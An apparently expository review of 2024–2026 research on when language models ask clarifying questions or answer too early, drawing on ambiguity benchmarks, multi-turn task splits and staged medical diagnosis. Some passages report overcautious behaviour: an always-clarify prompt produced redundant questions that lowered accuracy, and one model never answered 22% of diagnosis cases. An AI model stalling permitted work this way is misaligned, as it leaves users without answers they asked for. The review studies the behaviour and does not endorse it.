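Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, did not tell models that the requests were ambiguous. The standard prompt explained how to format an answer and a clarifying question, and let the model choose between them. The requests came from AmbigQA and from two sets of tasks about database queries and charts. For each interpretation of a request, the researchers listed the details that would identify it, such as which year the user had in mind. GPT-5 simulated the user and could reveal only those details. It supplied a detail when the tested model asked about it, and corrected the model when it answered on a wrong assumption. Conversations could last up to ten turns.

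By default, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly answered on the first turn. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88, although requests had an average of only 1.26 details to settle. Both models took about 1.9 turns per conversation. GPT-5.4 ended with the right answer in 63% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in 65%.

The researchers then told GPT-5.4 that every request would be ambiguous, that it should always clarify everything first, and that it should assume nothing.

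| Task | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, always clarifying | Turns, default | Turns, always clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 63.5% | 59.8% | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Database queries | 66.2% | 61.7% | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Charts | 69.5% | 70.1% | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Wrong assumptions on AmbigQA fell to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8 and accuracy dropped by almost four points. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since accuracy varied by only about one point when Dutta and colleagues reran another of their prompts five times. In the transcripts, they found that GPT-5.4 often split a point the user had already settled into finer distinctions and asked about those, or asked the user to confirm what they had just said. This may have led to the wrong answers, but they did not test whether it did. On charts, where the columns of a table limit what a request can mean,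 the model repeated questions much less and accuracy held up.

The instruction to assume nothing was extreme, so the result does not show that asking in general lowers accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 64.7% on AmbigQA in 2.1 turns when a more careful prompt told it to ask only about real ambiguities, put all its questions in one message, and accept each reply as final. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also reports problems with instructions alone, which led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information.

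Asking could not have improved accuracy much in this test, because the simulated user gave the same information after a wrong guess as after a question. If GPT-5.4 answered for the wrong year, the user named the right one.

Dutta and colleagues also count clean conversations, those without a wrong assumption or a repeated or irrelevant question. GPT-5.4 managed this in 32% of its AmbigQA conversations, about the same as a model that always picked one valid reading and never asked. The test has one conversation for each reading of each request, 3,649 conversations from 1,142 requests, so that model would be right in 1,142 of them, or 31%. Guessing the most likely reading would suit a larger share of real users, because some readings are more common than others. For charts, guessing a valid reading would have kept 33% of conversations clean, but GPT-5.4 reached only 20%, so many of its guesses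 probably matched none of the listed readings.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents that use software tools, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models in any of these tests. The tasks come in pairs. One version is complete, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or a tool that fails. To pass, an agent must carry out the first version and stop on the second, either by refusing or by asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the 263 pairs, and 13 of the 17 models passed fewer than half. An agent that decided at random whether to stop would pass at most 25% on average. Some agents cancelled a flight and only then found that they could not book the replacement. Because a refusal counts the same as a question, and many pairs involve no unclear request, these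 figures are only indirect evidence about asking. Developers have since released stronger models, which none of these benchmarks covers.

### The limits of simulated users

RegretBench penalizes models for the tokens they write but, like Herlihy and colleagues' film test, leaves out the user's time and effort. Dutta and colleagues' test counts the turns in a conversation, but extra turns don't affect accuracy. Both scoring methods make asking look less burdensome than it is.

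Other features of the benchmark favour guessing. Dutta and colleagues' simulated user checks each answer against a list and always notices a wrong assumption. Someone who asks a factual question usually can't do this, because they don't know the answer. If a model gives the career total of the wrong Clay Matthews without saying which one it means, the user may believe it. The benchmark therefore understates the value of a clarifying question to such users.

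Scores also depend heavily on which model plays the user. Dutta and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 against an ordinary simulated user, a language model told what the user wants and instructed to stay in character. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 63% when GPT-5 played this user and 45% when Phi-4, a much smaller model, did. Phi-4 made things up in 11% of conversations. With the restricted user, which can reveal only the listed details, accuracy was 62% with either model. The restriction makes scores repeatable but, as the researchers acknowledge, removes the unpredictability of real people.

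Less helpful users make clarification harder. Ta and colleagues repeated part of their test with users who were vague or contradicted themselves. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.1 questions per request with the cooperative user and 2.3 with the contradictory one, while its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate barely changed, but it asked 2.5 questions instead of 1.6. Tests with cooperative users therefore probably overstate how well models do in everyday use, though nobody has measured how often real users contradict themselves.

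Few of these benchmarks compare models with people, but *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) does. It contains 310 tasks in which a customer or game character makes an incomplete request, such as a pizza order with no size. A language model plays the customer from a script. Human participants obtained all the necessary details in 85% of tasks, Llama 3.1 405B in about 60% and GPT-4o in 51%. A model that guesses the right pizza without asking fails the task. This makes sense for measuring whether a model asks, but it also penalizes harmless guesses.

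### Disputes over what counts as ambiguous

Whether a model should ask may depend on what it knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has only learned about the 2016 film has no alternative to ask about, so a gap in knowledge is enough to explain its confident reply, without any pressure to answer. On AmbigQA, even the strongest model tested in the paper could produce far fewer valid answers per question than the annotators had found. Some failures to ask on that benchmark may therefore have nothing to do with conversational habits. However, a model that knows there are two films could still ask which one the user meant, even if it doesn't know who was in them.

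*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) makes a related distinction between ambiguity that shows in the wording and ambiguity that takes knowledge of the subject to notice. It leaves out the first kind when scoring response quality. The reference questions for those requests amount to "please be more specific", so a scorer can't use them to tell a good question from a lazy one.

Even when researchers agree that a request is ambiguous, they can disagree about whether answering it directly is a mistake. In CLAMBER, the correct response to "Tell me about the source of Nile" is to ask whether the user means the river or the board game. Gan and colleagues note that ChatGPT tends to answer the same request by describing the river. They do not consider this much of a drawback, because users who meant the game would have had to send a second message even if ChatGPT had asked.

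## Whether models notice what is missing

A model that answers "Tell me about the source of Nile" by describing the river may have considered the board game and dismissed it, or it may never have noticed the second meaning. The reply looks the same either way. If models notice that something is missing and answer anyway, the cause is more likely a learned habit of answering than an inability to notice what is missing.

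### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie's comparison of judging and answering helps to separate these explanations. It covered ten models and 1,000 questions drawn at random from AmbigQA. The dataset's annotators had marked 575 of these questions as ambiguous and 425 as clear. The judgment prompt included a definition of ambiguity. GPT-5 nano checked the models' answers for clarifying questions.

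The table gives percentages for six of the ten models.

| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 52 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 62 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 30 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 62 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
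| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70 | 68 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Eight of the ten models labeled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. None asked for clarification on more than 5% of them, and seven asked on fewer than 1%. GPT-4.1 must therefore have answered at least three quarters of the ambiguous questions without asking, even though it could label them as ambiguous.

The models asked even less when Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. With the passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 64% of the ambiguous questions instead of 55%, and flagged no more of the clear ones. Yet it asked about only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%. This is weak evidence because the drop is from about 13 replies to 2, but the number should have risen if noticing ambiguity led the model to ask.

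### How much the models recognised

These results overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity. Qwen 2.5 14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions but also 68% of the clear ones, so its flags barely distinguished between them. GPT-4.1 did only slightly better. Of all the questions in the sample, 58% were ambiguous, compared with 66% of those GPT-4.1 flagged. Some of its apparent false alarms may reflect readings that the annotators missed, but if it asked a clarifying question every time it flagged ambiguity, it would do so in response to about half of the clear questions.

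The wording of the judgment prompt probably contributed. Its definition of ambiguity included any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which describes a large share of questions. The model was also instructed to list the interpretations if there were several. A model may find a second reading when told to look for one but not think of it while answering.

The models also gave different reasons from people for calling a question ambiguous. Among the questions they correctly flagged, they pointed to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope, because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The models may therefore have flagged some questions correctly but misidentified what made them ambiguous.

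Other features of the experiment may have made the models look less aware than they were. When Su and Cardie did not ask for a judgment, they asked for a direct answer, which discourages questions. Their categories also do not distinguish a reply that covers both readings from one that picks a reading without saying so, although only the first shows that the model noticed the ambiguity. The labels from GPT-5 nano were also inconsistent. It labeled 0.3% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal, but only 92% as containing only an answer. Even if all the remaining replies contained questions, GPT-4.1 would have sought clarification on about 8% of ambiguous questions, far below the 76% it flagged.

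The ten models were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026. Newer models may be better at spotting ambiguity, but they still tend to answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly answered AmbigQA questions on the first turn when they could choose how to respond.

Researchers can avoid the problem of a leading prompt by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a question is ambiguous. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) finds a signal of ambiguity in a small subset of neurons while the model is still processing the question. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, uses probes to identify which type of ambiguity a question contains, and concludes that models represent the ambiguity but fail to act on it.

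However, a probe can pick up a pattern that the model never uses, such as a phrase common in ambiguous questions. *FinInteract* probed open models, because probing requires access to a model's internals, but based its conclusions about asking on closed ones. Two of the open models did ask questions, but failed to use the replies to answer correctly.

### Knowing which question to ask

A model can notice a problem and still fail to ask a specific question about it. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests programming agents on vague instructions, reports that the most common failure in single-turn tests was a silent assumption, such as taking "clean up" the data to mean deleting every row with a missing value. In other cases, the agent recognised that something was wrong but asked only "Can you provide more details?", without saying which details it needed.

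*QuestBench* tests this skill separately from the decision to ask. Each problem lacks exactly one necessary fact, and the model picks a question from a list. In a simple case, the model has to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, and the right choice is to ask how many she had at the start. The logic problems are harder. They give rules about a person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model must find the one property that would settle a question such as whether Alice is pleasant. The planning problems involve stacks of blocks whose starting positions are partly unknown.

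The best model, o1-preview, picked the right question for 91% of the school maths problems but only 50% of the logic problems. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on the planning problems, at 47%. The logic and planning problems offered about 40 options on average, compared with three or four for the maths problems. But a simple search program that looked five steps deep chose correctly for 81% of the logic problems. A habit of answering cannot explain why a model picks the wrong question from a list. It might explain some of the planning errors, since models seldom chose "not sure" there even when it was an option.

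The researchers also checked whether the models failed because the problems were too hard to solve. They kept only the problems that a model could solve in at least one complete version, and remeasured how often it picked the right question. GPT-4o's accuracy on logic stayed at 27%, but the filter is weak for logic because each answer is either true or false, so a model can pass by guessing. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on 1,101 of 1,150 problems, although it had picked the right question for only one. Guessing does not work for planning, where the filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 24% to 33%. Difficulty therefore explains some of the planning errors, but not most.

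### Several missing facts

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, by researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind, extends these problems to as many as four missing facts. On each turn, the model can either ask for the value of one fact or stop and answer. The main score is the share of tasks in which the model collects enough facts to determine the answer, whether or not it then answers correctly. The researchers score this separately from correctness because a guess can be right. With three facts missing from a logic problem, Gemini 3 Flash collected enough information in 41% of tasks but gave the correct answer in 68%.

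The prompt for the logic tasks stated that the initial facts were insufficient and that models had to ask before answering. This should counteract a habit of answering right away, so failures on these tasks are more likely to reflect poor judgment about what is missing.

In a separate test, models estimated how many facts were missing from logic problems, all of which were incomplete. They wrongly called a problem complete only 0.6% of the time, but because the test included no complete problems, this does not show that models can tell complete problems from incomplete ones. Models were much worse at estimating how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of problems missing one fact, 50% of those missing two, and 26% of those missing three. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

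Naming the missing facts was harder still. No model identified the exact set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% with three, and telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. In the models' written reasoning, mentioning the right facts as things to ask about predicted whether a model would go on to collect enough information, but general remarks that more information was needed did not.

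The next table compares logic problems with problems about gene networks, where the model must work out what state a set of interacting genes will settle into. Both kinds of problem are missing three facts.

| Model | Logic: collected enough | Logic: questions asked | Genes: collected enough | Genes: questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 4.7 | 80% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86% | 5.5 | 58% | 2.7 |
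| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 3.2 | 88% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 2.8 | 24% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28% | 3.7 | 25% | 2.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked roughly three questions in both domains, but they were usually the right three in the gene tasks and usually not in the logic tasks. Uneven skill at working out what to ask would produce this difference, whereas a general habit of answering early would not. GPT-5 kept asking questions after it had enough information in 82% of the logic tasks with three missing facts.

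A set of arithmetic problems with long chains of calculation provides better evidence for the habit. When a single fact was missing, Qwen3 30B asked for it in fewer than half of the tasks and answered without it in the rest. When three were missing, it asked an average of 0.8 questions. It did better when it could request everything in one turn, so it could often identify the missing facts but stopped before collecting them. That would be expected if each new turn were another chance to answer too soon. However, the arithmetic prompt also told models to use fewer turns when possible, and GPT-5 mini collected enough information in all of these tasks under the same instruction. In the logic and gene tasks, models often did better when they spread the same number of questions over several turns.

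A gap in knowledge can also keep a model from asking, as with the two Jungle Book films. A doctor who sees a patient with hand pain might ask whether the fingers change colour in the cold, then whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends, which suggests trigger finger. To test how much such knowledge matters, the researchers gave four models all 59 diagnostic flow charts behind the medical tasks. Accuracy rose substantially but remained well short of perfect, so the models also had trouble using the knowledge they were given.

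### Making models wait

If models stop asking questions too early out of habit, blocking early answers should help. The researchers tried this on logic problems with three missing facts. Whenever a model tried to answer before asking three questions, the software rejected the answer and prompted it to ask a question instead. The model chose its own questions and could stop at any time after the third.

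| Model | Collected enough, normal | Collected enough, early answers rejected | Questions asked, normal | Questions asked, early answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 56% | 66% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28% | 53% | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 83% | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86% | 89% | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Rejecting early answers led both Qwen models to collect enough information more often. The changes for gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5 mini were small enough to be due to chance, probably because these models seldom stopped before the third question anyway. Qwen3 30B gained the most, with about a third fewer failures, but it still collected too little information in 47% of tasks. In those tasks, it either asked for the wrong facts or stopped too soon after the third question.

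The experiment did not measure the accuracy of the final answers, but a rough estimate is possible for Qwen3 30B. The model solved 98% of these problems when it had all the facts. Its overall accuracy in the normal condition was 62%, which implies it was right about 48% of the time when it lacked facts, no better than a coin toss. If both rates stayed the same, rejecting early answers would have raised its overall accuracy to about 74%. That gain is about half the gain in collected information, because some of the early guesses were already right by luck.

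The Qwen models also became more cautious after a rejection, asking more additional questions than the three-question minimum required. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* suggests that they had not known their information was insufficient until the rejection. If they had known and answered only out of habit, they would presumably have answered as soon as the software let them. But a rejection also signals that the other party wants more questions, and a model trained to follow instructions might respond to that signal without changing its estimate of what it knows. The researchers see the gains as evidence of an ability that correction can bring out, not of good judgment about when to stop.

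Removing the prompt's reminder that the initial facts were insufficient had a similar effect. Without it, Qwen3 4B collected enough information less often, by 14 percentage points in the logic tasks and 8 in the gene tasks. For Qwen3 30B, the rate fell 14 points in the gene tasks but showed no clear change in logic. GPT-5 mini did about as well without the reminder in both. The smaller models seem to have depended on being told that information was missing.

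A more direct test would be to stop the model just before it answers and ask whether it has enough information to answer the question. If it wrongly replies that it does, it has failed to detect what is missing. If it replies that it does not, but still answers when allowed to continue, the cause is a habit of answering.

### How much each explanation carries

Failure to notice ambiguity explains only a small part of why models don't ask for clarification on short ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on about 0.3% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, but on about 78% of the ambiguous opening requests in ClarifyMT-Bench, where the prompt offered a question as one of two permitted replies. The requests were different, but 78% is close to the 76% of Su and Cardie's questions that GPT-4.1 flagged as ambiguous when asked to judge them. Going by those judgments, an inability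 to recognise ambiguity accounts for roughly a quarter of the cases where it did not ask. In the rest, it could have recognised the ambiguity and answered anyway.

The model may never check for ambiguity unless the prompt tells it to, so it did not necessarily have the second reading in mind and suppress it. That habit of answering would need a different remedy from answering despite a known doubt. Neither possibility explains where the habit came from. Su and Cardie suspect it comes from training that rewards answers over questions, but their experiment did not test this.

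For problems that lack several facts, not knowing what to ask explains more of the failures than answering too early does. Models underestimated how much was missing and chose the wrong facts even when the prompt required them to ask, and making them wait fixed only a minority of the failures. The smaller Qwen models both stopped too early and asked poor questions. Neither problem explains much of GPT-5's behaviour on the logic problems, where it nearly always collected enough information and usually asked for more than it needed.

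## What an early answer costs in long conversations and in medicine

If a model guesses wrong about which sport "football" means, the user can correct it with one more message. The wrong guess does little harm only if the model handles the correction as well as it would have handled a clear request, and if nobody acts on the first answer. Experiments with long conversations have tested the first condition, and the second matters most in medicine.

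### How an early answer affects later turns

A chat model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A guess in one of those replies becomes part of the text the model builds on, alongside the facts the user supplied.

Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so the model answers three hours. Then the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay now gains only 12 an hour, so the correct answer is five hours. A model that patches its old answer instead of starting again might add only the 1.2 hours needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in the first three hours, and answer 4.2 hours.

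The snowball problem comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which split about 600 complete instructions into pieces like these. The first piece gave the goal, and a simulated user then revealed at most one more piece per turn, choosing the relevant one if the model had asked for it. Laban and his co-authors tested 15 models on six tasks, with ten runs for each instruction and more than 200,000 conversations in total. They also gave the models each original instruction whole and, to check the effect of the rewording, all the pieces as a bullet list in a single message.

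On average, models scored 39% lower when the pieces arrived over several turns than when they had the whole instruction. With the bullet list, they scored 95% as high as with the whole instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The table gives the scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100.

| Task | Whole instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
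| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The scoring favoured the split conversations. A model could answer on every turn, and only its best attempt counted, so a wrong early answer did not directly lower its score. By the last turn the model had every fact it needed. Most of the loss must therefore come from the effect of the earlier turns on the later ones. The simulated user also volunteered the missing facts whether or not the model asked. A real user might not, and then the model would never get the chance to correct its guess.

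Besides answering early, models neglected the middle of the conversation in the summary task, where documents arrived in batches. By the eighth turn, 20% of their citations were to the newest batch and only 8% to each of the second and third. The researchers also tried translation as a seventh task and found no loss in performance. A model can translate a new sentence without changing the earlier translations, but a new condition on a database query can change the whole query. Spreading a task over several turns seems to hurt performance mainly when later information changes the earlier answer.

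### Ability and consistency

The researchers separated what a model can do at its best from how much its results vary. For the ten scores *S* that a model earned on one instruction, they defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

When the pieces arrived over several turns, the models could still do most of the tasks, but much less dependably. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction reached about 50 points.

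Aptitude is a lenient measure, though. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, a model that solves a problem in two runs out of ten still gets full aptitude for it. A model can therefore succeed much less often while its aptitude falls only a little.

Reducing the randomness of the models' output did not solve the problem. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points with whole instructions but about 30 with split ones. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

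### What restating the request can repair

The length of the answers suggests that models were patching their earlier attempts. On most tasks, the first attempt in a split conversation was about as long as an answer to the whole instruction, and each later attempt was longer. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in split conversations and 668 otherwise. Material left over from earlier attempts would explain the extra length.

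A further experiment gives better evidence that the earlier turns continue to hurt the model's performance. At the end of a split conversation, the simulated user told the model that its previous answers were wrong, restated every piece in a bullet list, and let it try again. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. GPT-4o-mini improved from 50.4 to 66.5, compared with 84.4 in a new conversation.

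Restating everything recovered about half of the loss. Both models had all the information in one message, so the other half comes from what preceded that message. The cause could be the model's own wrong answers, the user's scattered remarks or the news that earlier attempts had failed, and the experiment does not separate these. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends that users have the model consolidate all the requirements, then paste the result into a new conversation. Warning models that the request would probably be incomplete and take several turns improved scores by only about 1%.

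### When the first answer came

An appendix to the same paper shows that conversations scored higher the later the model first attempted an answer, which is what should happen if early answers cause the damage. The analysis covers only the Python and maths tasks, because on the other four tasks models nearly always answered on the first turn. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, then 40.5, 51.7 and 60.4 in the next three fifths, and 64.4 in the last.

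The paper reports this pattern for every model, but three of the 15 scored lower in the last fifth than in the fourth. One of them, DeepSeek R1, fell from 66.4 to 50.2.

These figures show a correlation. The models chose when to answer, and whatever led a model to wait may also have made it more likely to succeed. If a model detects missing information in a run, it probably also understands the problem well in that run. The mix of tasks may also contribute to the correlation, if models tend to wait longer on the task they find easier. Conversations stopped as soon as an answer was right, which could exaggerate the pattern further. If the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place, a correct first answer would always count as coming at the very end.

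*Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that read images, shows how much such selection can matter. The researchers split pictures into layers, each with one object or the background, and questions into short pieces. On each turn, the model had to either answer or ask one clarifying question. For the 11 open models, accuracy was 39% when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, about 46% in each of the next two fifths, and 47% in the fourth. It fell back to 40% in the last fifth. The researchers suggest that a model that had not answered by then usually could not put the picture together. Timing made little difference for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model in the study, whose accuracy stayed between 83% and 87%.

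Teja and colleagues call their timing data observational and say that forcing models to commit at a fixed turn would settle the matter. They also found that nearly three in ten correct answers came before the model had seen the part of the picture that supported them, so some early answers that look like good judgment were lucky guesses.

Restating the request worked better here than in the text experiments. When the picture was visible throughout and only the question arrived in pieces, the open models averaged 46%. Repeating the full question at the end raised this to 67%, higher than the 60% they scored when they had the full question from the start. The earlier turns evidently did no lasting harm, possibly because the answers were only a few words long and the models had less to patch than in a program or a database query.

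### Newer models

The models in the original experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of the same tasks with eight models, several of them much newer. The models averaged 91.7% accuracy when they had the whole task in one message and 55.4% when the task arrived over several turns. The researchers scored only the final reply, so a model got no credit for a correct answer that it later spoiled. The drop is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 39%.

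The next table shows results for four of the newer models. The first number in each cell is the percentage correct when the whole task was given in one message, and the second is the percentage correct when it was given over several turns.

| Model | Python | Maths | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
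| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

The problem has nearly disappeared in programming for three of these models. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding agents and coding conversations may be responsible. If so, the weakness comes from training and can be avoided in dialogue. Performance on the other three tasks has not improved in the same way.

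On the database tasks, five of the eight models scored either 42% or 43% over several turns, although they differed widely on other tasks. Something in the database tasks or their scoring may be limiting all five. The limit isn't fixed, though, because one of the five reached 64% after further training on split conversations.

Strong results in programming can also be fragile. In one variation, the user sent two extra messages that clarified a requirement without changing it. Accuracy on the Python tasks fell from 99% to 68% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 88% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 5, but by only one point for GPT-5.6 Luna. In another variation, the user proposed a change and then rejected it. Average accuracy over all the tasks fell from 55.4% to 47.4%, and about 60% of the new errors contained the rejected proposal.

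In that case the outdated information came from the user, not from a guess by the model. Models seem to have trouble discarding outdated information in general, and their own premature answers are one source of it. Chen and colleagues did not record when models first answered, so their results do not show how much of the loss comes from answering early.

### Diagnosis in stages

A doctor usually learns about a patient in stages, from the first complaint to the examination and then the test results. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, turned 1,035 written cases into conversations that reveal the evidence in stages and tested 11 models on them. In one condition, the multiple-choice question about the diagnosis came first. The researchers told the model to wait to answer until it had enough information, and it could change its answer later. In the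 other condition, the evidence came in the same order but the question came last, so the model could not answer early.

This design comes closer to testing cause than the timing data do, because the researchers controlled when the model could answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the largest set of cases, which came from US medical licensing questions.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
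|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were much worse than its final ones, but the option to answer early barely changed its final accuracy, which was 94.8% with the option and 95.0% without it. It corrected a wrong first answer in 20% of cases and abandoned a right one in under 2%. By contrast, Med42-v2-70B, an open model tuned for medicine, ended almost 11 points lower when it could answer early. Several small open models also ended lower when they could answer early.

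The better models therefore recovered here, whereas models in the split-instruction experiments often did not. The form of the answer may explain the difference. Switching from option B to option D is easier than removing a mistaken assumption from a program, and the list of options stays the same as the evidence comes in. When a model can recover, the harm in a staged diagnosis depends mostly on whether someone acts on its first answer. A patient who closes the chat after the first reply has only that answer, and GPT-5-mini scored 76.5% on its first answers.

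Models differed greatly in how long they waited before answering. In cases with nine turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered on turn 6.5 on average, GPT-5-mini on turn 3.7, and Med42-v2-70B on turn 1. Med42-v2-70B almost always answered after seeing only the question and the options, before any information about the patient. Waiting also had a drawback, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 never answered 22% of the licensing cases when the question came first, even after it had all the evidence. Its scores in the table leave those cases out. When the question came last, it failed to answer only 2%.

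Laboratory results seemed to trigger early answers. Fang and colleagues moved the results to different points in ten-turn cases and recorded when GPT-5-mini first answered. The model first answered on the turn with the results in 75% of cases when they came on turn 2, 14% when they came on turn 5, and 8% when they came on turn 10. These percentages are rough, as they match counts of 27, 5 and 3 out of 36 cases. Part of the decline is expected, because the model had often already answered by turn 5.

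Answering based on a test result is not always premature. Early results led to relatively little extra error for diseases that doctors diagnose largely from laboratory tests. Extra errors were more common for conditions such as skin and nerve diseases, where test results are less useful for diagnosis.

### Ordering too few tests

Doctors have to order the evidence that a staged test supplies automatically. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in which they had to request each piece of information. On every turn, a model could either ask for one item, such as a blood count or a biopsy, or commit to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the choice of long-term treatment.

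The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%, and the average was 56%. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the third, and several models asked for only one or two items before committing. The exact diagnosis and the treatment often depended on genetic results, which became available in the third round.

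Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. But extra requests might not have raised a given model's score, since a model that knows more medicine probably orders better tests and also interprets them better. The set-up may also have discouraged requests. About 41% of requests produced no new information, because the item did not exist, was not yet available or needed a different request, and the software ended a case after too many wrong requests.

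Early mistakes tended to persist. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the third round. About half of the diagnoses that started out right were no longer fully right by then, but mostly because the standard had risen. For example, "acute myeloid leukaemia" could be fully correct at first but only partly correct once genetic results called for a specific subtype. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

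The problem was rarely visible in the models' written reasoning. Another model graded the reasoning of 17 of them against a checklist designed for doctors, and 91% of the samples met the threshold for high quality. It found reasoning errors, such as premature closure, in only 9%. The list of errors deliberately excluded incomplete investigations. Each step can look sound even when the model failed to order a test it needed, so a doctor who checks the explanation could easily miss the problem.

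### Questions from patients

Handler and colleagues at Stanford tested whether five models recognise when they should not answer at all. They used 861 questions from HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 191 adversarial requests that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. They also used multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. They ran every test twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a safety prompt instructing models to express uncertainty or abstain.

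The table gives the percentage of premature answers, first with the basic prompt and then with the safety prompt.

| Model | HealthBench | Adversarial requests | Multiple choice (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 | 64 → 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 | 81 → 65 |
| Grok 3 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 | 75 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 | 55 → 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 | 78 → 53 |

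The HealthBench average of 30% with the basic prompt combines kinds of question with very different results. It includes 250 questions that gave enough context, so a direct answer to them could not count as premature. Without those, the average would be about 42%. Models answered prematurely in 73% to 96% of cases on 181 questions that lacked context but showed no sign of danger, and in 5% to 36% of cases on 180 questions that lacked context and might be urgent.

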